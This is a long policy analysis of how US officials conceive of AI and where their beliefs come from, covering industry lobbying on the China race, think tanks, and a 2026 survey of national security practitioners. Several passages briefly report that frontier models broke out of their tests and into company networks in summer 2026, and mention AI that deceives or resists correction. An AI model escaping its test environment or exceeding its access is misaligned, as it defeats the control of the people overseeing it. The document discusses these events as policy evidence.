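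Some American politicians have publicly described AI as an actor. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the campaign website If Anyone Builds It, collects examples from both parties. One speaker told a committee that AI as smart as a person could deceive people and have "a mind of its own" in warfare. In the summer of 2025, another asked whether a government's loss of control could produce an "independent AGI or ASI actor" that the whole world would have to deal with. A third feared that the race to be first in AI might also be "the race to be the first to lose control", which directly challenges the idea of superintelligence as a wish-granter.

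The site supports a book that warns against building superintelligence, so it selects statements that support that warning. The statements also differ in what the speakers are claiming. Several speakers report what knowledgeable people fear without saying they share the fear. One legislator refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but was objecting to a ten-year ban on state AI laws and defending states' rights.

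It is also hard to tell from officials' actions whether they see AI as a tool or as an actor with its own aims. After the summer's incidents, Representatives Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. They would have had reason to ask even if they thought the company had only been careless with a tool.

CNAS made a more cautious version of the case in December 2025, writing that nobody knows whether people could control AGI, but that this uncertainty doesn't excuse policymakers from taking precautions. An official can accept this without believing that AI will have aims of its own, as long as the possibility seems serious enough to consider.

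### AI as a strategic environment

Some practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find another fault with the usual picture. One complained that officials see AI as something to acquire and not as "a strategic environment that reshapes deterrence, escalation, and decision timelines". On this view, AI affects people whether or not they choose to use it.

If AI lets a rival's aircraft change course and attack within seconds, a government's officers have less time to decide, even if the government keeps AI out of its own air defenses. Harm may also come from the way systems interact. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and automated trading programs probably played a part. This could happen without any program departing from its owner's instructions. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that pause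 trading.

Another respondent thought the decisive competition might be over which country's models become standard in the governments, armies and businesses of third countries. A country that concentrated on building the first superintelligence would neglect this competition.

The survey does not show how common the environment conception is, because it came up in answers to an open question and the researchers attribute it only to "some responses". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute that ran the survey, give it more emphasis in their foreword. They cite Andy Marshall, who advised the Pentagon on long-term competition for four decades and thought the worst strategic error was to misjudge how well one's own institutions could adapt. They want the military to redesign how it fights instead of buying better versions of what it has.

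Viewing superintelligence as an environment gives officials little to act on. A tool has an owner who can answer for it and an actor can be monitored, but an environment has no owner and offers no target for monitoring. The idea is also consistent with almost any event. It is most useful as a correction to plans that consider only a government's own systems.

### What to fear, measure and fund

The table sets out the priorities that follow from each conception.

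| Conception | Fear | Measure | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish-granter | A rival gets superintelligence first | The lead over rivals | Chips, data centers and protection against spies |
| Tool | Accidents, misuse and concentrated power | Actual use and reliability | Training, public data and defenses for hospitals and power grids |
| Actor | Systems that deceive people or resist correction | Behavior when a system does not expect a test | Research on alignment, monitoring and ways to shut systems down |
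| Environment | Escalation faster than people can manage | Time left for human decisions, and which models other countries depend on | New military plans and channels for talking to rivals |

Some of these priorities conflict. An official who sees superintelligence as a tool has reason to welcome published model weights, because they spread power and let more people find flaws. An official who sees it as an actor with its own aims has reason to worry that nobody could recall a dangerous system after publication. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, because a policy that reduces one danger can increase the other.

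Other measures are useful under every conception. Narayanan and Kapoor list early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. These are robust choices in Lempert and colleagues' sense. But they require resources, and agreement has not been enough to get them adopted. As of May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had not yet seen concrete federal action even on proposals that both sides supported, such as audits and transparency requirements.

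Incident reports are especially valuable because officials can read the same event differently. If an agent leaves its test and enters a company's network, an official who thinks of AI as a wish-granter sees a weapon that the country must own before its rivals do. One who thinks of AI as a tool sees a badly sealed test, and one who thinks of it as an actor sees a system that ignored its limits. One who thinks of it as an environment asks how long the company had to respond. To test these readings, officials need to know the agent's exact instructions, what access it had, whether it hid what it was doing and how long it took anyone to notice. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that three reports on the summer's incidents varied widely in detail and rigor, and they ask what a standard disclosure form should look like.

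## Where officials' beliefs about AI come from

Much of what officials know about the break-ins of summer 2026 comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which built the models and ran the tests. This is usual with frontier models, whose developers know the most about them and also have the most to gain from what officials conclude.

### What the government cannot check

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners to name the biggest gap in how the national security community understands AI. Many answered that the government lacks people with the technical skill to judge AI, and so depends on the companies that sell it. One called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Another feared that companies would use this dependence to put profit ahead of the public interest. That would be a form of regulatory capture, in which officials serve the industry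 they should oversee.

Other respondents said the government cannot test frontier models independently. They said it has underinvested in testing for years and has no reliable benchmarks of its own, so decision makers take companies' claims "on faith rather than measurement". This slightly overstates the problem, since a small center in the Commerce Department published its own tests of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025. But a few tests of finished models do not help an official decide about a system that only its maker has used.

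Officials who depend on companies and cannot run tests themselves may dismiss a true claim about AI as easily as they accept a false one. One respondent complained that AI companies keep promising that everything is possible while their models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today". Another thought that national security officials still had no idea how fast the technology was about to move.

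These findings come from an optional, open-ended question, and the researchers don't report how many people gave each answer. The respondents were also mostly criticizing their own community, and people may notice others' ignorance more easily than their own. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

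### How companies used the race with China

The best-documented belief to pass between industry and government is that the United States is in an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is based largely on a study by one of the publication's journalists with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, which traced how the technology industry used the race to promote policies it favored. The article covers events from 2017 using advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions, contracts, donations and government appointments, and adds interviews with China specialists.

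The idea of an AI race with China began with a real policy, a 2017 plan by China's State Council to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate about a scandal over the misuse of its users' data. He warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Military suppliers made a similar argument. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

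Companies also used the AI race to argue against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". California's governor vetoed the bill, though his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models. The suggestions OpenAI sent the White House in 2025 for the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that Anthropic and Google also framed their submissions around international competition.

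Some evidence suggests that industry figures can influence officials' beliefs about AI. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, has said that policymakers who favor regulation change their tone when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. But an investor may overestimate his own influence, and politicians may tell him what he wants to hear. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses connected unrestricted AI development with American values and that several senators then made the same connection, though they may have believed it before the hearings.

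The belief also came from outside the companies. In January 2025, within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). He was responding to a real Chinese success. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, concludes that government actors and policy commentators largely drive the narrative because they see military uses for AI. It lists the companies' commercial interest among critics' objections.

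*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the AI industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. One such case was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, greatly overestimated how many the Soviet Union had. Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961 by giving the government a count that did not depend on the Air Force. Officials have no comparable independent way to measure how close any country is to AGI.

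Officials who believe the United States is in an AI race with China can still disagree about what to do. Under President Biden, officials who feared that China might reach AGI first tried to slow it down by restricting its access to advanced chips. Under President Trump, officials who doubt that AGI is near say that winning means getting other countries to use American technology. Companies also give officials conflicting advice. Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future", while Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, saw an opportunity to spread American technology, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

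### Think tanks and former colleagues

Officials also get their ideas from commissions, research institutes and people they used to work with. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Several people who later worked on Biden's controls came from a small circle that included the commission and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

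The Trump administration draws instead on technology investors and people from AI companies. David Sacks, its former AI adviser, had invested in several AI companies. His colleague Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior technology official, came from Scale AI.

Officials also leave government for AI companies. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, has counted 98 former senior Biden officials who did so. According to the group, one of them, Katrina Mulligan, worked at the Pentagon and now runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Anthropic has an advisory council of former security officials, including Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS. Fontaine also sits on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

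Jobs and grants make it easy to mistake one source for several, though they do not prove that anyone changed their mind. Suppose an official thinks a claim is 50 percent likely to be true, and each independent source that makes it doubles the odds that it is true. If a company executive, a think tank and a former colleague make the claim independently, its probability should rise to 89 percent. If the think tank and the colleague are repeating the executive, it should rise only to 67 percent. If they are repeating an executive who would have made the claim whether or not it was true, it should stay at 50 percent.

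Officials can hear the same idea from several sources that openly share an origin. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that democracies build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals, and he credited the strategy to a RAND draft. Officials who encountered the strategy both in his essay and at RAND would not have heard two independent arguments for it.

### The company blueprints of July 2026

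In July 2026 the companies stopped taking similar public positions. Their models had broken into outside systems, and the Chinese company Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3, which performed about as well as the best American models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the proposals that followed. The last column of the table adds what each author sells.

| Date | Author | Proposal | Business |
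|---|---|---|---|
| July 14 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | A body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government to test models before release, at first voluntarily | Mostly access to closed models |
| July 24 | Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia | Support for open-weight models, which help American developers and defenders | Chips for anyone who trains or runs a model |
| July 27 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Mandatory safety tests, and tighter limits on the chips and copying methods that help China | Access to closed models |
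| July 28 | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone, so that a few companies and governments do not control the future | Advertising, in apps used by billions |
| July 28 | More than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories | International tools for slowing development if AI moves beyond human control | Their own labor, often paid partly in shares |

Most of these proposals would help the companies that made them. Nvidia can sell chips to people who download open models, while Anthropic loses customers to free Chinese ones. The employees who signed the petition, however, could lose money in a slowdown, so it is somewhat better evidence of what they believe. Still, some may have expected that a slowdown would never happen, or that it would protect their companies' lead.

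Sam Altman took both sides. OpenAI signed Huang's letter, and Altman said its researchers had helped shape the petition. In meetings with the administration, though, he talked mostly about the abilities of Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, so officials had to rely on OpenAI's own account. When Astra came out in September, it performed about as well in mathematics as OpenAI had suggested. Mathematics was the ability outsiders could check most easily.

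The effect of the proposals is unclear. The administration was preparing a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, and Axios interpreted the proposals as attempts to influence it. Around the same time, lawmakers moved to require a "kill switch" for AI systems, but the break-ins alone could have prompted them to do so.

### Sociotechnical imaginaries

The AI Action Plan begins by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Officials who join the government now work from that premise, even if no one has lobbied them. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, calls such shared pictures sociotechnical imaginaries, which she defines as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. An official may change their mind about AI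 overnight, but an imaginary outlasts individual officials because governments keep repeating it in plans, budgets and speeches.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three influential texts about AI by the future each describes, whose interests and values it favors, how it sees science, and how much choice it leaves people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants an international "off switch". In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen says technology can solve every material problem and treats regulators as obstacles. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on AI's harms to marginalized communities, wants those communities to be able to refuse harmful systems.

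Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three movements make fewer policies seem possible. People who fear extinction want central control, accelerationists like Andreessen reject regulation, and some critics of AI think its harms run too deep for reform to work. A conception can remove a possible state of the world (a column) from the decision table, and an imaginary can also remove an option (a row). For example, someone who considers AI's advance inevitable will not list "hold back" as an option.

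The study covers one text from each movement, each written by an advocate, so it shows which visions officials could adopt but not whether they have adopted them. The category also fits human extinction poorly, because Jasanoff's definition covers only futures that people want.

In an earlier study that Oldenburg and Papyshev cite, Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) looked at governments more directly by reading AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four countries described AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argue that this becomes self-reinforcing, because a government that has invested in a promise then needs it to come true.

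### The case against AGI talk

Critics say companies benefit when officials organize policy around AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that predictions of an AGI arms race justify investments such as the $500 billion Stargate data center project and let companies shape the rules in their favor. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the race gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects AI already has on their citizens.

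Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, explains how this might happen. He helped write a paper on six traps that researchers fall into when they make AGI their goal. One is "generality debt", in which people put off hard decisions because they expect AGI to solve the problem later. For example, a government might approve more energy use for AI in the hope that AI will work out how to stop climate change. Another is "normalized exclusion". Companies say AGI will transform work, but labor unions have had little say in it.

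Companies can benefit from warnings about AGI as well as from promises. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Hindustan Times that when OpenAI calls its technology dangerous, it also implies that the technology is powerful and deserves investment and "privileged regulatory status". eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the charge "perplexing". Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* makes a similar point about Amodei's September essay, which appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to go public. Global Times is Chinese state media, so it has its own reasons to discredit an American proposal to slow down.

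Some critics say companies call AI safe to avoid regulation, while others say companies call it dangerous to bring about regulation that keeps out competitors. These suspicions may be justified, but they do not help an official decide which claim is true, because a company could have a commercial motive for making either one.

The claim that AGI talk crowds out present harms also has weak support. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", yet the administration he advised discouraged states from regulating AI, so rejecting the idea did not make it more interested in present harms. Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026) reports that a study led by the university's AI Accountability Lab identified 27 patterns of industry influence in research literature and media reports.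 University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that companies' dominant arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are red tape. Companies can make both arguments without mentioning AGI, and industries have made them for decades.

Salvaggio's evidence on timing is also weaker now. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That is a narrower question than whether AGI is near, because developers can also change their methods. Since the survey, AI has solved famous problems in mathematics. Salvaggio's argument about definitions is stronger. In a March 2025 podcast, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's AI adviser, shifted among several meanings of AGI, from systems that can do almost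 anything a person can do at a computer to systems that can replace people in demanding jobs.

### Ben Buchanan's account

Buchanan is the clearest example of an official who says he was convinced by evidence. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he describes a small White House team that paid attention to scaling laws and computing power, and acted on chips before most people saw what was coming. The timing supports his account, since the administration announced its main chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Buchanan had also studied the subject before he joined the government, as his host noted in a 2024 conversation at CSIS, a Washington think tank. By 2025 he expected transformative AI before the end of the decade and was trying to persuade others to prepare for it, according to Lee's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* (2025).

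He was partly independent of industry. He came to the White House from CSET. OpenAI researchers published some of the best-known work on scaling laws, but other laboratories checked the results. After leaving government he became an adviser to Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, though this may show only that he and Anthropic already agreed.

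In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed with Klein that AGI would matter a great deal but objected that he was much too certain it was close. Whether or not today's systems count as AGI, their progress since then has been closer to what Buchanan expected than to what most skeptics did. This counts in Buchanan's favor, but evidence that AI is becoming powerful is not evidence that China's government is racing to build AGI, and officials often heard both claims from the same people.

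### Telling capture from persuasion

An official has been persuaded, rather than captured, if the same evidence would have convinced someone with nothing to gain. Captured officials may be just as sincere, so asking officials about their motives will not show which has happened.

Khong could compare what officials said in meetings with what they said in public because the government had released private records. Similar records on AI would show whether officials formed their views before or after companies briefed them, and whether they changed their minds when the evidence went against a company. Most of these records will probably stay closed for years.

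Researchers can already check whether officials who accept a company's forecasts also accept the policies it proposes. The claim that AI will soon be very powerful does not imply that developers should get free use of copyrighted books, or that only companies able to afford expensive tests should release models. If an official believes a laboratory's forecasts but supports rules the laboratory opposes, persuasion is the better explanation. Biden's chip controls only partly pass this test, because they reduced Nvidia's sales but Anthropic wanted them.

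When the administration changed in 2025, AI policy changed direction even though the models were the same. Different companies had access to the White House, but the new officials also had different politics, so researchers cannot tell how much of the policy change came from the companies.

Independent testing would give officials a better answer than any of these comparisons. When a company previews an unreleased model, an agency could write down what the company says the model can do, then run its own tests and record which claims were correct. After several releases, officials would know how far to trust each company, including when it says that its model is dangerous.

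## What surveys, interviews and public statements show

While the private records stay closed, researchers who want to know what officials believe about AI must ask them or read their public statements. The most detailed attempt is a 2026 survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Its best-known result is that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That figure is based on about half of the participants and is easy to misread.

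### Who answered the survey

The institute offered 350 people $150 each to answer more than 70 questions, which took 30 to 50 minutes, and 111 finished. Eighty-seven percent of respondents serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, almost half had worked at the Pentagon, 36 percent at the State Department and a third in the White House or the offices attached to it. A few had been under secretaries or lieutenant generals. Researchers seldom get people like this to fill in a questionnaire. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, where survey co-author Bridget Williams works, had previously found the group very difficult to reach.

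The respondents are also unusual officials, since 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy and 85 percent deal with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. An ambassador or a budget director who rarely thinks about AI may still have to make a decision about it, and the survey gives little evidence of what such a person would do. The 87 percent also includes both current and former officials.

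The institute collected answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026, soon after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos model and just before the first news that frontier models had broken out of their tests. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said she was sure the breakouts would have influenced the results. They would probably have made respondents more worried about control, so the answers are best read as a baseline from before that news.

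### Forecasts of AGI and loss of control

Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AGI, which the researchers defined as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median 50 percent date was 2032, and four in five respondents gave a date no later than 2035. The median for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents thought AGI would never develop into it.

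Seventeen respondents, about 15 percent of the sample, gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 10 percent date that came after their 50 percent date. The researchers kept the middle date and discarded the other two. These respondents had trouble with the format or rushed through it, which is a reason not to treat any of the numerical answers as very precise.

The researchers also asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents said 10 percent or more. But answers clustered toward the two ends, with few near the median. A quarter of respondents gave 15 percent or less, and another quarter gave 75 percent or more. An official who sees only the median in a briefing might think respondents are moderately worried, when one group is fairly calm and another expects AI to escape human control.

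Respondents disagreed just as much about whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI. Thirty-nine percent were confident that they would, 5 percent were very confident, and 39 percent were skeptical. Several respondents pointed out in open answers that the government has no process for acting on a warning. None of the 42 people who answered an optional section on cybersecurity was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace. Nearly half said it would depend entirely on how the system was built and set up.

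Respondents were much less worried about catastrophe, which the survey defined as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. About 60 percent put the chance below 5 percent, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. By contrast, the typical respondent thought there was a one-in-three chance that AI would escape human control within a decade.

These answers are consistent if respondents understood loss of control broadly, to include a model breaking into a company's network for a weekend. They are harder to reconcile under the narrow meaning. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes the question as being about AI that operates beyond human control with no way to regain it. If respondents understood it that way, many must expect a permanent loss of control that kills relatively few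 people. This could happen, for instance, if people gradually hand over decisions and cannot take them back. Thirty-nine percent of respondents named this gradual loss of human agency among their top three threats.

The ambiguity affects which policy an official should choose. In the illustrative decision table, with a 50 percent chance that AI is an ordinary tool, an official who puts the chance of uncontrollable AI at 33 percent should deploy in stages, which scores 6, compared with about −8 for holding back and −39 for racing. An official who puts it at 4 percent should race, which scores 48, compared with 35 for deploying in stages. The typical respondent gave a figure close to 33 percent when asked about control and close to 4 percent when asked about catastrophe. Which figure belongs in the table depends on how bad respondents think a loss of control would be, and the survey had no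 question about that.

### The 61 percent

To get the headline figure, the researchers compared how likely respondents thought an AI-caused catastrophe was by 2050 with how large a risk of catastrophe they would tolerate for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. When asked what risk they would tolerate, 35 percent set the limit below 1 percent and 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, including 12 percent who would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

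Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these, 45 percent (about 25 people) estimated a risk above their own limit, 16 percent (about nine) put the risk and the limit in the same range, and the remaining 22 put the risk below the limit. The 61 percent figure combines the first two groups.

The nine people in the middle could be above or below their limit. Respondents chose from ranges, so someone who thought the risk was one in 10,000 and would accept up to one in 200 would have chosen "below 1 percent" both times and been counted as at their limit. If all nine were below their limits, the share at or above would fall to 45 percent. The 34 people counted as at or above their limit are 31 percent of everyone who took the survey. Another 55 respondents did not give a usable pair of answers, and their views may differ from those of the people who did.

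It is also unclear whether respondents who put the risk above their limit think pursuing AI leadership is too dangerous. The first question covers a catastrophe caused by anyone's AI, including a Chinese system or a terrorist's copy of an open model. Suppose an official thinks the risk is 8 percent if the United States pursues leadership and 7 percent if it does not, and would accept no more than 5 percent. She counts toward the 61 percent, but she might sensibly support pursuing leadership because giving it up would reduce the risk by only one percentage point. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask for the risk with the policy and without it.

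That may explain why the same people were so evenly divided about policy. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent chose a balance, 32 percent leaned toward safety or strongly prioritized it, and 29 percent did the same for speed, a difference of about three people between the safety and speed groups.

Even so, only 39 percent of the respondents who gave numbers for both questions thought the risk was clearly within their own limit. They know the subject and mostly come from institutions that tend to favor American technological leadership, so one might have expected more of them to find the risk acceptable.

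In their foreword, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner say they were looking for a "Compton Constant" for AI, named after the limit Arthur Compton supposedly set on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. The comparison is weak because Compton was deciding about a single test that his own side could call off. There are also doubts about whether he ever set a limit.

### From the report to the publicity

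The report gives exact numbers where it presents the 61 percent, but the claim is broader elsewhere. According to a chart caption in the appendix, "most experts" placed the risk above their threshold, but only 45 percent of the 56 did. Shanahan and Reiner describe the finding as based on conversations with over 100 experts. The institute's press release attributed the view to a majority of national security experts and did not mention that only 56 people had answered both questions.

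Other results changed in a similar way between the report and the publicity.

| Subject | Answers in the report | How the institute or its launch panel put it |
|---|---|---|
| AI outside human control within ten years | Median estimate of 33 percent, with half of the answers between 15 and 75 | Institute for Security and Technology: 33 percent of respondents expected it. Mauro, quoting Tkeshelashvili: respondents are "very confident" that it will happen |
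| Rules on cyber risks from AI (42 people) | 93 percent chose some kind of standard, and 26 percent chose mandatory federal rules across sectors | Institute for Security and Technology: 93 percent favored mandatory regulation |
| AI and biological weapons (25 people) | 33 percent said AI already raises the risk meaningfully, and 37 percent said it will within two or three years | Mauro, quoting the panelist Melissa Hopkins: 70 percent said it already does, and 33 percent said it will |

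The first row contains a common mistake. A median estimate of 33 percent means that half of the respondents gave that number or a higher one, not that a third of them expected the event. The share who thought it more likely than not must lie between a quarter and a half, so the press release may be roughly right by accident, but "very confident" is wrong either way.

Another result looks suspicious. Respondents rated a list of diplomatic risks from one to five. More than a third gave the top rating to the lack of international norms for military AI, and nobody gave it to any other risk. The respondents agreed on little else, so a mistake in processing the answers seems at least as likely as a unanimous view that no other risk deserved the top rating. The institute repeated the result in its press release.

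The survey still has value. Its publicity exaggerates the results in the direction that suits the Future of Life Institute, which paid for the work and campaigns against superintelligence, but the report also includes many findings that don't help the institute's case, such as the even split over speed and safety. Anyone citing the survey should quote the numbered findings rather than the foreword or the press release.

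### Which conceptions the answers fit

The researchers did not ask whether respondents think of AI as a wish-granter, a tool or an actor, but some of the answers fit one conception better than the others. The most common worry was misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. 72 percent of respondents put this among their top three threats, and 51 percent included automated disinformation, the next most common choice. Both worries fit the idea of AI as a tool, since the danger comes from people using AI that does what they tell it to do. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have favored those near the top of the list.

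When respondents had to choose which kind of AI developers should prioritize, only 10 percent chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Narrow systems with high autonomy and general systems with low autonomy each got 28 percent. Yet companies that aim at superintelligence are trying to build systems that are both general and autonomous, and the case for racing assumes that owning one would be the greatest prize.

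When asked what AI offers humanity, more than half of the respondents mentioned health, some of them hoping for cures for most diseases, and more than a quarter mentioned material abundance, which one called "functionally infinite". No single theme won a majority on national security, but respondents tended to see the opportunity more in preventing a war, through earlier warnings and international rules, than in winning one. A vocal minority held that the real advantage lies in American primacy. Six in ten wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and one in ten were opposed. More than half expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

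Most respondents therefore appear to hold more than one conception, or at least to take more than one column of the decision table seriously. Staged deployment looks best to people in that position. This fits the 38 percent who chose a balance between speed and safety, although people also choose "balanced" when they have not made up their minds.

### Expecting a disaster first

Policymakers were pessimistic about government well before ChatGPT. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and the end of 2020 about catastrophic risks from new technology. All of them worked on AI or biotechnology, some as civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others in civil society and the private sector. The researchers began with trusted contacts, whom they asked to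 suggest others. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and followed a guide of open questions about the dangers of the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were dealing with them and what stood in the way. Nathan and Hyams then labeled passages in the transcripts by topic and idea, grouped the labels, and looked for patterns that recurred across the interviews.

The interviews had four themes. Interviewees doubted that existing policies would work. They were realistic about the pressures of competition between countries and short political horizons. They believed individual officials could still make a difference, often by choosing the right words. Several placed their hopes in scientific bodies, funders and investors outside government, who could set standards.

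Several interviewees also thought that governments would act only after a sizable disaster. In late 2019 a senior adviser pointed out that the United States had rethought threats to its territory only after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and feared the same would happen with pandemics. "Something's going to happen," the adviser said, and by the time the need for preparation was obvious it would be too late. Covid-19 spread around the world within months. One person who had written AI policy, asked about a sudden international crisis involving AI, was not sure what the response would be.

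Nathan and Hyams acknowledge that their method has limits. Sixteen people cannot represent all policymakers, and themes show the range of opinions but not how common each one is. People who worry about catastrophe may also have been more likely to agree to an interview about it. But unlike any evidence from 2026, the interviews took place before most officials had heard of large language models, so the doubts about government cannot be a product of the recent excitement over AI.

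Foreign policy experts made a similar prediction in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 of them about the world in 2035. More than 70 percent said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change in how countries govern AI, according to Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Only 5 percent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. Respondents thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules, but Brandt and Segal call the prospect of one dim. Their summary does not explain how the council chose the experts or how many declined, and it gives no breakdown by occupation, so it is weak evidence about officials in particular.

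Forty-six percent of the CFR experts expected a few actors to control the development of frontier AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected the ability to develop it to spread to dozens of countries and other groups. Brandt and Segal suggest that the first group expects better models to keep requiring more computing power, while the second expects a breakthrough to make them cheap to build. Anyone in the second group should doubt that the first owner of a superintelligence could keep its lead in the race, unless it used the superintelligence to stop everyone else from catching up.

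The hope that Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had for organizations outside government also looks misplaced now, at least for companies. Three-quarters of the CFR experts expect nonstate actors to gain leverage over governments, and nearly 70 percent expect AI laboratories to be the most powerful of them. The experts listed regulatory capture among their main worries. The 2020 interviewees had mostly been thinking of scientists and standards bodies, though one said that the real decisions were probably made in private finance.

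Events in 2026 partly test the prediction about disasters. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By May 2026 some officials in the same administration were reconsidering, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. A new frontier model had changed their minds without a deadly disaster. Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026) reports that the administration signaled interest in negotiating limits on AI with China that spring, after Anthropic announced its model's hacking abilities.

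A demonstration was therefore enough to make officials reconsider. The summer's break-ins were closer to an accident, but they seem to have had little effect on the president. In September he told reporters that he had no concerns about the speed of AI progress, except that the United States might fail to win. So officials can change their views without an alarming event, and such an event doesn't always change them. However, the CFR experts were predicting changes in governance, which are harder to bring about than changes of mind, and they had in mind an accident much more serious than the summer's incidents.

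### Choosing words for an audience

The interviews under Nathan and Hyams's third theme, influence, suggest that officials' public statements are an unreliable guide to their beliefs. One interviewee had learned that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and preferred the term "tail end risk mitigation". Another, who had moved from the civil service to a nonprofit, looked forward to being able to raise the subject with a four-star general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". A third described asking a finance ministry to fund "preparedness" and having to explain what the word meant and what return it would bring.

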